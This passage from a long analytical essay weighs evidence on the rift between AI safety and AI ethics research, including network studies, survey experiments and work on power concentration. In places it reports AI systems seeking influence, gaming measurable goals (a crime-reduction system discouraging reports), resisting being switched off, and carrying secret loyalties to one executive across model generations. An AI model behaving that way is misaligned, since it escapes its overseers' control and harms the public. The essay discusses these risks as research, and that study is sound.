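This complicates the study's picture of two isolated camps. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who are "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That can't be right, because by their rules a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers. The two could never have written a paper together, so a network of pure authors would have a homophily of exactly 100%. The ties that cross the divide must involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side, presumably the side with more of their keywords. The percentages for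 each field and for the whole network are consistent only if every counted tie belongs to one of two groups. The 83.1% therefore means that about five out of six ties join people who lean the same way, many of whom have some work on the other side.

If authors picked papers at random from the 6,442, about 59% of those with two papers would be mixed, and about 81% of those with three. The actual figure of 51% is lower, so authors are more specialised than random choice would make them, but many are still not very specialised.

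A mixed label isn't strong evidence of interest in the other field, either. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so one phrase could be enough to make a paper mixed. Someone who has written four papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and mentioned misinformation in one of them also counts as mixed, though she may never have read a paper from FAccT.

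The pure safety label is just as loose. "Out-of-distribution", "testing" and "validation" all count as safety terms, and the instructions for the language model defined AI safety as a technical field that includes robustness and interpretability. Many of these authors are probably ordinary machine learning researchers with no connection to LessWrong, effective altruism or the quarrels of 2023. *Whose Safety?* found that safety grew from 0.5% of papers at ten major conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics, and growth that fast brings in many people who have never heard of those quarrels.

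### The bridges between the fields

Roytburg and Miller report in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the table behind that figure is about authors. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and counted how many of these chains pass through the authors with the most collaborators. The top 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the chains, and the top 1% were on 58.0%.

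Compared with chance, these numbers are less striking than the homophily result. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the chains, and the top 1% carried 52.9%. Almost any two groups of researchers are connected mainly through a few very well-connected people. The difference from chance is statistically significant, but it is less than two percentage points for the top 5%.

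AI safety also depends on such people within its own field. *What holds AI safety together*, a preliminary analysis of 200 well-known safety papers by social science doctoral students, describes a network that a small group of researchers with several affiliations keeps connected. These researchers are less than 10% of all authors, but they make up more than 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lie on the shortest paths between others. Commenters complained that 200 papers was too few, and the students agreed that they needed to check a larger collection.

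Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors to see how fragile the links were. Without the top 100, the share of chains that run through the top 1% drops from 58% to zero. They call this extreme fragility and write that connectivity fell much faster than in the random networks. Their table contradicts that comparison, since the share also drops to zero in both kinds of random network. With 200 authors removed, the share for the top 5% fell by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties.

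Homophily rises from 83.1% to 85.8% without the 100 most connected authors, to 89.7% without the top 200, and to 90.7% without the top 400, who are about 9% of the network. The most connected authors therefore account for a disproportionate share of the collaboration between the two fields. This is partly because they write more papers, which gives them more chances to work with people in the other field. Still, if a few dozen of them retired or lost interest, the two fields would collaborate noticeably less.

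The divide also looks different when measured by chains of co-authors rather than by homophily. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. The figure is 23.6% for two safety researchers but only 15.0% for two ethics researchers. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a random safety researcher than of another random ethics researcher. Safety researchers form a fairly tight cluster, while ethics researchers are scattered, and some are closer to that cluster than to one another.

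Roytburg and Miller suggest that two disputes lie behind the separation. One is over the complaint that work on extinction diverts resources from present-day harms, and the other is over engineers' objection that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. Either could discourage collaboration, but the study doesn't test them against more ordinary explanations, such as attending different conferences or working in different departments. It also combines all six years, 2020 to 2025, in one network, so its single figure can't show whether homophily rose after the public fight of 2023, as we would expect if the fight had driven the fields apart.

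### Four ways to treat another field

Co-authorship shows who works together but not what they think of everyone else. Two researchers who never collaborate may admire, attack or know nothing about each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to separate these possibilities by scoring the text of each paper. The latest version of their study, from October 2026, covers 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the two fields. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each one from 1 to 4 on two scales. (For 19 of the papers they had no full text, and they left those out of the results.)

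*Engagement* measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions and priorities, or the tension between the fields. *Integration* measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one argument. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
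| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

The disengagement category covers 95.4% of all the papers, mostly narrow technical or empirical studies that measure success with numbers and take their goal for granted.

Radical confrontation means rejecting the other field's way of seeing the problem. One example from the ethics side is Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. Another ethics paper, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote without naming, dismisses loss of control as "an extremely premature set of concerns" because AI has to work before it can work too well.

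In compartmentalized coexistence, researchers use ideas from both fields without discussing where the fields disagree. For example, one team asked members of the public to deliberate on how a language model should behave, then used the results to align it. The team combined public participation, which AI ethics researchers often advocate, with alignment, a safety technique, but did not engage with the main worries of AI safety.

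Critical bridging combines the two fields and takes their disagreement seriously. In a 2020 paper, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that dividing research into near-term and long-term problems causes confusion and adds to conflict between the communities.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by reading all 172 papers that it had placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if persuaded. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62 and left 163 papers in the rare modes, but the later figures partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons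 were.

The check on disengagement was also limited. Even if all 100 papers checked had been labelled correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean about 100 mislabelled papers among the 3,373, three times the number labelled confrontational. But even if all of them were confrontational, confrontation would still make up less than 4% of the literature.

### Silence is much more common than hostility

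Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 are from AI ethics and 6 are from AI safety. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely to attack the other field, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This supports Häggström's impression that, in the public quarrel, calls for the other side to withdraw came mostly from ethics.

The two fields also often ignore each other. Among ethics papers, 75% never refer to AI safety, while 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Of the ethics papers that do refer to safety, 5.5% are confrontational, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that refer to ethics. Most references on both sides are brief and not developed further.

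Six papers is fewer than we would expect if safety researchers had been trying to expel ethics from the field, as the Edinburgh anatomists expelled the phrenologists. The six also don't appear to be about which subjects belong to whom. The examples that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote from the safety side include an argument that machines should be stable and safe rather than full moral agents, and a philosophical defence of the idea that language models can have beliefs. No safety researcher in their examples says that power or inequality is a subject for someone else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that much of the dispute is more about how capable AI can become than about moral values.

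The published record therefore fits better with researchers quietly sorting themselves by topic than with open expulsion. A researcher who considers inequality an ethics topic can write about something else and not cite the people who study it, without attacking anyone.

A safety researcher who avoided AI ethics because of the rivalry would leave the same publication record as one who had never thought about AI ethics. Most papers about how a model represents grammar don't discuss competition law, and that isn't evidence of a rivalry. To show that 95.4% is unusually high, someone would have to score two neighbouring fields whose researchers get on well, such as computer security and software engineering, in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't make such a comparison.

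A paper can be scored as disengaged even if it uses the other field's topics or methods. The model was instructed not to count such use as engagement, so a safety paper on fairness gets the lowest engagement score if it never discusses AI ethics as a field. Such borrowing is common. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified papers by the risks and remedies they cover, disengaged safety papers drew 28% of their categories from the ethics list, and disengaged ethics papers drew 17% from the safety list. Safety researchers seem more willing to take up ethicists' subjects than to debate with them.

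Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted the papers into numerical summaries of their meaning and found that safety and ethics papers became more similar from year to year, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. They warn that this may partly reflect the spread of AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike. If it reflects a real change in subject matter, it counts against the idea that the rivalry drove safety researchers away from the topics of AI ethics.

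The study may understate friendly contact between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out work that describes itself as "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into AI safety, because they found the term's practical meaning unclear. Researchers who do that work are among the most likely to connect the two fields. The study may also understate hostility on the safety side, because it left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and people are ruder on forums than in papers.

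### Injustice, openness and races

Ethics and safety papers differ most in how much they discuss injustice. Words such as "injustice" and "disparity" appear almost only in ethics papers, as do methods that give affected people a say in how a system works. Ethics researchers have mostly studied harms that have already happened, while safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Rivalry could explain this difference, but it could also arise because future systems have not yet harmed anyone whom safety researchers could interview.

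Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record which risks and remedies each of the 163 papers in the rare modes discusses and what position it takes on them. They didn't check this step against independent human judgement. The codes fell into 15 themes, and ethics and safety papers did not differ significantly in how often they discussed any of them. Open disagreement was also rare, with papers endorsing a risk or remedy in 71% of cases, accepting it with conditions in 26%, and rejecting it in 1.4%.

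The two fields come closest to arguing about power when they discuss openness. Anyone can download and run an "open-weight" model, so its maker can't withdraw it or control what people do with it. Safety researchers mostly study such models as a source of misuse, because terrorists can download them too. Ethics researchers ask who controls AI when models are closed and who can afford to use it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this as a central disagreement about how much centralised control is justified. They found that confrontational papers hardly ever discuss the misuse of open models, while papers that combine the two fields often do.

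This disagreement suggests how separation could do harm even without hostility. A safety researcher might recommend that only a few licensed companies hold the most capable models. She may have good evidence about bioweapons but none about monopoly, since the people who study monopoly write for other conferences. Her proposal would make those companies more powerful, and her reviewers probably wouldn't object. The arguments overlapped somewhat, however. In 2019 Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya wrote that decisions about publishing AI research involve a trade-off between malicious use and "concentration of power".

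Competition between developers is much less divisive. Between 13% and 16% of the papers in each rare mode discuss how a race makes companies or countries cut corners on safety, and even the confrontational ones largely agree that it does, though they dispute whether rivals could make credible promises to slow down. Races are a structural risk, and safety researchers who engage with ethics clearly discuss them rather than leaving them to ethics researchers.

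Safety researchers haven't left accountability to the ethics field. Of the 38 safety papers in the critical bridging mode, 13 discuss public oversight, including independent audits and incident reporting. Only 1 of the 21 ethics papers in the same mode does so, though 7 of the 26 confrontational ethics papers do. The numbers are small, but one would expect the reverse if safety researchers regarded accountability as a subject for ethicists alone.

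Papers that engage closely with the other field most often discuss whose values an AI should follow. About a third of them deal with moral reasoning or with training systems on human preferences, compared with about a tenth of disengaged papers. Confrontational papers often question whether people's conflicting values can be combined into a single target. Critch's fellow students were asking much the same thing around 2010, and it is now one of the few topics the two fields discuss with each other.

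### Where power appears

The detailed counts in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's appendix split questions of power between a list of safety risks and a list of ethics risks. The safety list includes political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups. The ethics list includes companies capturing governance and regulation, the surveillance of workers, and the effects of automation on wages and jobs. A safety researcher using these lists would look for AI-assisted coups but leave companies that buy influence over their regulators to ethics researchers.

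The counts themselves are low almost everywhere:

| Risk | On which field's list | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | Ethics | 843 |
| AI systems pursuing instrumental goals | Safety | 120 |
| Corporate capture of governance and regulation | Ethics | 75 |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapon design | Safety | 21 |
| Political destabilisation and coups | Safety | 20 |
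| Wage polarisation, displacement and mass unemployment | Ethics | 15 |

(Instrumental goals are things an AI might want as a means to almost any end, such as resources or avoiding being switched off.)

Coups come up about as often as weapons of mass destruction, one of the risks AI safety is best known for. It is hard to say that safety researchers avoided political power in particular if they published equally little on bioweapons, unless the bioweapons research is elsewhere, such as in confidential reports.

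The figure of 15 for wages and jobs poses a different kind of problem for the sorting hypothesis. If safety researchers left distribution to AI ethics, ethics researchers hardly studied it, at least in these papers. They may have left it to economists. For the case of the insurance company that lays off 90% of its staff and comes to dominate its market, this is worse than a clear division of labour, because researchers in each field could assume that those in the other were studying it.

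Power is more prominent among the few papers that engage with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the concentration of AI power in about 25 of the 163, slightly more than the 21 or so that discuss catastrophic and existential risks. Concentration of power appears in 14% of the papers that practise compartmentalized coexistence, 15% of those that practise critical bridging and 19% of the confrontational ones. Contact between the fields may lead researchers to think about power, or researchers who already think about power may be more likely to read both literatures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not apply the same codes to the disengaged papers, so these percentages cannot be compared with figures for that group.

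Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated data, but it includes only six safety papers that are hostile to AI ethics. That is far too few to test whether researchers who are hostile to the field write less about power than those who ignore it. Such a test would require matching forum posts, where hostility is easier to find, with the same people's research. It would also require papers from before and after spring 2023, to see whether anyone who had been writing about power stopped.

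## Do extinction risk and present-day harms compete for attention?

People in each camp have accused the other of taking attention away from their concerns. In 2023, critics of AI safety argued that warnings about extinction distracted from the harm AI was already doing. According to a comment under the essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Yudkowsky thinks that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" derailed the effort to prevent extinction. If attention is zero-sum, each camp has good reason to resent the other, and safety researchers have a reason to avoid working on monopoly and inequality, because any time they give to these problems is taken from preventing extinction.

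### Extinction headlines and everyday worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

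Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how many points the extinction headlines raised or lowered the ratings.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000 people, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
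| The same, 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same, 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that stay statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

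The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not make it seem less capable of causing immediate harm. In February, they even raised ratings of its capacity for immediate harm.

The exception is a drop of 0.42 points on the ten-point scale in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. That drop was larger than the headlines' effect on answers about existential risk, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). When Hoes and Gilardi asked again in June, they found a rise of 0.11 points (P = 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way). The June result therefore rules out a drop as large as the one in May, but not a drop of 0.1.

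No other team appears to have repeated these experiments. The closest to a replication is a course project from around the end of 2023, with only 82 respondents. Those who answered questions about AI safety first were no less concerned about biased AI afterwards, and were somewhat more supportive of policies against it.

Hoes and Gilardi have had some success in changing the debate, or at least in getting people to acknowledge that it had changed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, responded to their paper by saying publicly that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and he thought the evidence was against both kinds.

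The experiments provide less evidence on Yudkowsky's complaint. One group read only about immediate harms, so the design could show whether such headlines reduce worry about extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi concentrate on whether headlines about extinction reduce worry about immediate harms.

### Worry is cheap

Survey respondents can rate every danger nine out of ten without having to choose between them. In their first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks and sign a petition, which are closer to real choices, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

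Voters can see AI as an extinction risk without considering it a top issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

Research on climate change separates worry from attention more carefully. Some psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces old ones. Others expect worry about one danger to spill over to the next, as *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* explains. The pandemic let researchers test both ideas. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. The respondents'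 concern about climate change hardly changed, but the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, while worry about climate change did not fall.

Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried people are. If AI is similar, worry is the resource least likely to run out. But the hypothesis about AI safety concerns what researchers work on, and a researcher can become more worried about both deceptive models and monopoly without having more time to work on them.

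Even so, a field's total time can grow as more researchers join it. Suppose, using invented figures, that warnings about extinction triple the number of safety researchers from 100 to 300, while the share who study power falls from 10% to 5%. The number who study power would still rise from 10 to 15, so someone who complains about the share and someone who celebrates the total could both be right.

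### Searches, grants and laws

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyses the distraction argument at the level of institutions. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't entirely neutral.) In its reconstruction of the argument, talk of extinction brings hype and investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies direct public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. According to the argument, these effects together distract people from the harm AI does now.

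They found little evidence for any of the four. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and it could also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one meant to prevent catastrophes.

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on the conclusion itself comes largely from Erich Grunewald, who looked in 2023 for signs that AI ethics had suffered from that spring's sudden interest in extinction risk. Grunewald used Google searches since the start of 2022 to estimate how interest in extinction from AI affected interest in other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. For each standard deviation increase in interest in extinction, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for Emily Bender, who co-wrote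 the Stochastic Parrots paper, rose by 0.4.

Funding followed much the same pattern. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The best example of extinction risk competing with present-day harms for attention is the British government's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to extinction.

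Grunewald admitted that each piece of evidence was weak and that the statistical model was certainly too simple. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so grants made in August could reflect decisions from before the spring. The figures also cannot show how much AI ethics would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the distraction argument, and news coverage doesn't support one either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news media around the world, found that 50.6% of articles focused on societal risks and 7.24% on existential risks.

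The course project with 82 respondents went further and argued that each camp benefits from attention to the other. Its main example was a group of members of the European Parliament who wrote their own version of the pause letter. They were sceptical about extinction risk, but their letter may have helped speed up the EU's AI Act, which included transparency and accountability rules that both camps had reason to want.

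Concentrated power is almost absent from this evidence. Grunewald tracked searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics, autonomous weapons and copyright, but not for monopoly or corporate power. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and feels closer to the safety camp, also listed "concentration of power" among the concerns of the camp that focuses on current harms. The list is a small piece of evidence that the two camps divided issues between them. But Grunewald was trying to make peace between the camps, and the list doesn't show that Grunewald wanted safety researchers to leave the subject alone.

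### Remedies that conflict

One reader of the course project thought its conclusion was a little too convenient. Many policy analysts who worry about extinction want, or used to want, only a few companies to develop advanced AI. This would reduce racing between companies, but it would also concentrate power. The reader added that a government that took extinction seriously enough would be willing to sacrifice civil liberties, which nobody would accept if they thought the risk was low.

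The author replied that other policies such as tax reform and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restrains large technology companies, could undo the damage from concentrated power. These policies work only if governments can still impose them. In the insurance example, ministers who depend on the dominant company for tax revenue are unlikely to restrain it.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* finds the conflict in the same place, although its author is much more worried about extinction than about bias. The essay argues that measures against everyday harms rarely make extinction more likely and often help to prevent it, but that measures against centralised power can make it harder to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, and vice versa. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there are some trade-offs, but they give a milder example, that removing bias from training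 data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

This matters for the hypothesis about AI safety because the studies that found no competition mostly asked about bias, misinformation and jobs, where the remedies are compatible with those for extinction risk. The remedies are most likely to clash over power. A safety researcher could correctly conclude from these studies that AI ethics doesn't threaten her work and still see a campaign against monopoly as a threat.

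### Specialists are not the public

Hoes and Gilardi studied ordinary people, who mostly have no career or reputation at stake in the answer. The commenter who brought up Yudkowsky's complaint suggested that the result might hold only for people with a superficial interest in AI, since strong partisans of each camp can be very dismissive of the other. Specialists do seem concerned about power, at least when they come from many fields. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, 23.5% put the centralisation of power among their top three worries. But the climate research suggests that the scarce resource may be something other than concern.

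A specialist field can also overlook a danger because of how it defines its terms, even if no one becomes less worried about it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that if the AI safety community defines its subject as catastrophic harm from future systems, it automatically gives lower priority to work on other harms and excludes the people who know most about them. Swoboda and colleagues unintentionally provide an example in their paper on whether talk of existential risk makes people overlook other problems. They note that philosophers count permanent dystopias as existential risks, but they restrict the term mainly to extinction because most of the debate is about extinction. That choice is sensible for their purposes, but it largely leaves permanent tyranny out of the paper.

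*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), a review, interprets the evidence similarly. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction risk distracts individuals from present-day harms, but they don't show whether it diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as one saying that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. The readings had no significant effect on the ratings.

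That result is weak evidence because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. A simple comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, and an effect that size would be very large for a five-minute read. At most about ten of the experts were safety researchers. None of the nine statements concerned present-day harms or power, but one expert raised the subject when Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. The expert answered that people expect it to come from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as growing inequality.

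### How to test the specialists

A better study would make safety researchers choose between projects. For example, 300 of them, including people who review grants, could each score a dozen short research proposals and divide a budget among them. The organisers would then pick one participant at random and fund that person's choices, so that giving more to one project would leave less real money for the others. Six of the proposals would be technical, on topics such as deceptive models. The other six would be about structural risk, including one on how an insurer that replaced its staff with AI might gain influence over its regulator.

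Each structural proposal comes in two versions with the same methods, budget and expected results. One describes a loss of human control over institutions, in the vocabulary of AI safety, and the other describes power asymmetries and distributive justice, in the vocabulary of AI ethics. Every researcher sees three proposals in each vocabulary, chosen at random. The study compares scores within each person, so it doesn't matter that some people give high scores to everything. With 300 participants, it would probably detect a penalty for ethics vocabulary as small as 0.13 standard deviations of one person's scores.

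Before scoring the proposals, the researchers would read one of three articles: a warning about extinction, an AI ethicist's attack on AI safety, or a neutral article about computer chips. If the warning led them to move money from structural proposals to technical ones, that would be the crowding out that Hoes and Gilardi looked for among the public but didn't find. If the attack had that effect, the result would support the rivalry hypothesis. If structural proposals scored badly regardless of the article read and the vocabulary used to describe the proposals, the explanation would more likely be skills, methods or a considered judgement about risk.

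The organisers should ask participants what they think of AI ethics at least a month beforehand, so that the question doesn't reveal what is being tested. They could then check whether the penalty is larger among people who dislike AI ethics, as the rivalry hypothesis predicts.

The articles are the weaker half of the design. With 100 people per article, the study would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and reading one article is far less exposure than reading LessWrong for ten years. Finding no effect would not rule out harm from the rivalry. The vocabulary test doesn't have this problem, because the researchers in it would already have had those ten years of exposure.

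## How much effort power and structural risk receive

Safety researchers and their funders choose between technical and structural projects every year. Their publications, staff numbers and grants give a rough idea of how much effort goes into questions of power, and surveys give an idea of how much they think should go into them. If they put in less effort than they think they should, that would suggest neglect.

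### Structural work before 2025

Allan Dafoe, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in August 2018. His summary of the risks begins with lost jobs, inequality and a world market controlled by a few companies, then moves to stronger totalitarian states, instability between great powers and a race that sacrifices safety. The first half of that list could have come from an AI ethics paper, so Dafoe evidently considered distribution part of his subject. But a research agenda mostly lists work for other people to do, and writing one takes far less effort than doing that work.

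Half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a forum post from March 2019, is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The other half is about a structural problem, that machine learning works best on goals people can measure. For example, a police force can train a system to reduce reported crime, but the system might do it by discouraging people from reporting. Christiano expected companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to such systems. The measured results would keep improving while people gradually lost the ability to steer society towards what they actually wanted.

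*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is entirely about distribution. It proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach roughly 1% of the world's economic output. In 2021 Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Each company does what its owners ask, but together they use up resources that people need, and no single owner can afford to stop.

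Safety researchers also kept writing about the subject at the height of the public quarrel. Weeks after the Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement, its director, Dan Hendrycks, and two colleagues published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which lists concentration of power among the malicious uses of AI and has a long section on AI races. These works show that well-known safety researchers could publish on power, jobs and inequality without leaving the field, but they are a small selection and can't show how common such writing was.

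### Three arguments from 2025

Most of the detailed work on power concentration is recent. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the Oxford research organisation Forethought, wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to the subject. In her forum post *New 80k problem profile*, she wrote that people hadn't been thinking seriously about it for very long. The three works she named as the best so far, one of which she co-wrote, all came out between January and April 2025.

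*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, starts from the idea that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people lose ways to object, such as going on strike. The losses also reinforce one another. A company that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that speed up automation. None of this requires an AI to rebel or a person to plan it. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in an irreversible loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

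*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, is about people who seize power on purpose. Coups have always needed many helpers, so soldiers and officials can stop one by refusing to take part. If AI systems did their work, a leader would no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and a small group that has sole access to the best systems. Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that each generation of AI could build a secret loyalty into the next, until a government was relying on systems that would obey one company's chief executive. The proposed defences include training AI to follow the law and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems.

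*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their people, because they can get rich without a healthy, educated workforce. In an invented example, good schools cost a government $10 billion a year and raise tax revenue by $15 billion. Even a cynical minister would pay for them. If AI did most of the work and the schools raised only $2 billion, he would pay only if he cared about children or feared the voters. Drago and Laine expect companies and states to lose interest in people in this way, and they want ordinary people to have their own powerful AI before that happens.

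The example of the insurance company that replaces its staff and ends up with obliging ministers shows how these arguments differ. *The Intelligence Curse* explains why ministers would listen to the company and not to the people it laid off. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how the same thing could happen in every industry at once, and why even the company's directors might lose their influence. *AI-Enabled Coups* says little about this case because nobody in it seizes power. A coup is a kind of misuse, though an automated economy would make one easier.

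The table shows how far the topics of these works overlap with those of AI ethics.

| Date | Work | Structural topics | Also topics in AI ethics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Dafoe's agenda | Jobs, inequality, oligopoly; totalitarianism, war, races | The first three |
| 2019 | *What failure looks like* | Decisions based on what is easy to measure | Partly, since ethicists also study misleading metrics |
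| 2020 | *The Windfall Clause* | Who gets the profits from AI | Yes |
| 2021 | Critch's production web | Automated companies that nobody can stop | Corporate power, yes; loss of all human control, no |
| 2023 | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Entrenched regimes, races | Mostly no |
| 2025 | *Gradual Disempowerment* | Declining need for people in the economy, culture and state | Labour, yes; loss of all human control, no |
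| 2025 | *AI-Enabled Coups* | Loyal AI in armies and governments | Mostly no |
| 2025 | *The Intelligence Curse* | Lost bargaining power of workers and citizens | Yes |

Despite the rivalry, safety researchers wrote about wages as well as coups. *The Intelligence Curse* is as much about labour as many AI ethics papers, and it came out in the same month as *AI-Enabled Coups*. But the two fields overlap less than their shared topics suggest. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never got any better than it is today, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range already seen in history. She is mainly concerned about what happens when AI can do nearly all human work. Many AI ethics researchers study the moderate kind of concentration, and some of them doubt that the kind that worries Hadshar will ever arrive.

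### Counting people

80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who work on AI-driven power concentration, and even fewer who work on it full time. Another estimate, from 2026, puts the full-time number at perhaps a dozen. William MacAskill guessed the same year that the AI safety and effective altruist communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to extreme power concentration, after adjusting for quality.

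These estimates agree when checked against a headcount from September 2025, which put the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, for a total of 1,100. If "a few dozen" means 36, there are about 31 safety staff for each person working on power (1,100 ÷ 36). MacAskill's range implies that between 11 (1,100 ÷ 100) and 110 (1,100 ÷ 10) people work on power, and 36 falls within that range.

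The estimates could hardly have disagreed, since any number from 11 to 110 would have counted as agreement. They are also less independent than they look, because MacAskill and Hadshar both work at Forethought. And they use different units. MacAskill included money, 80,000 Hours counted people who may spend only a day a week on the subject, and the headcount added up full-time equivalents.

The headcount also has problems. Its compiler included only the organisations he could find, and estimated their staff mostly from their websites. A researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley replied that the centre had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 in the count. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, said the count's figure of 25 for that centre was too high, because perhaps only a quarter of those people did relevant work.

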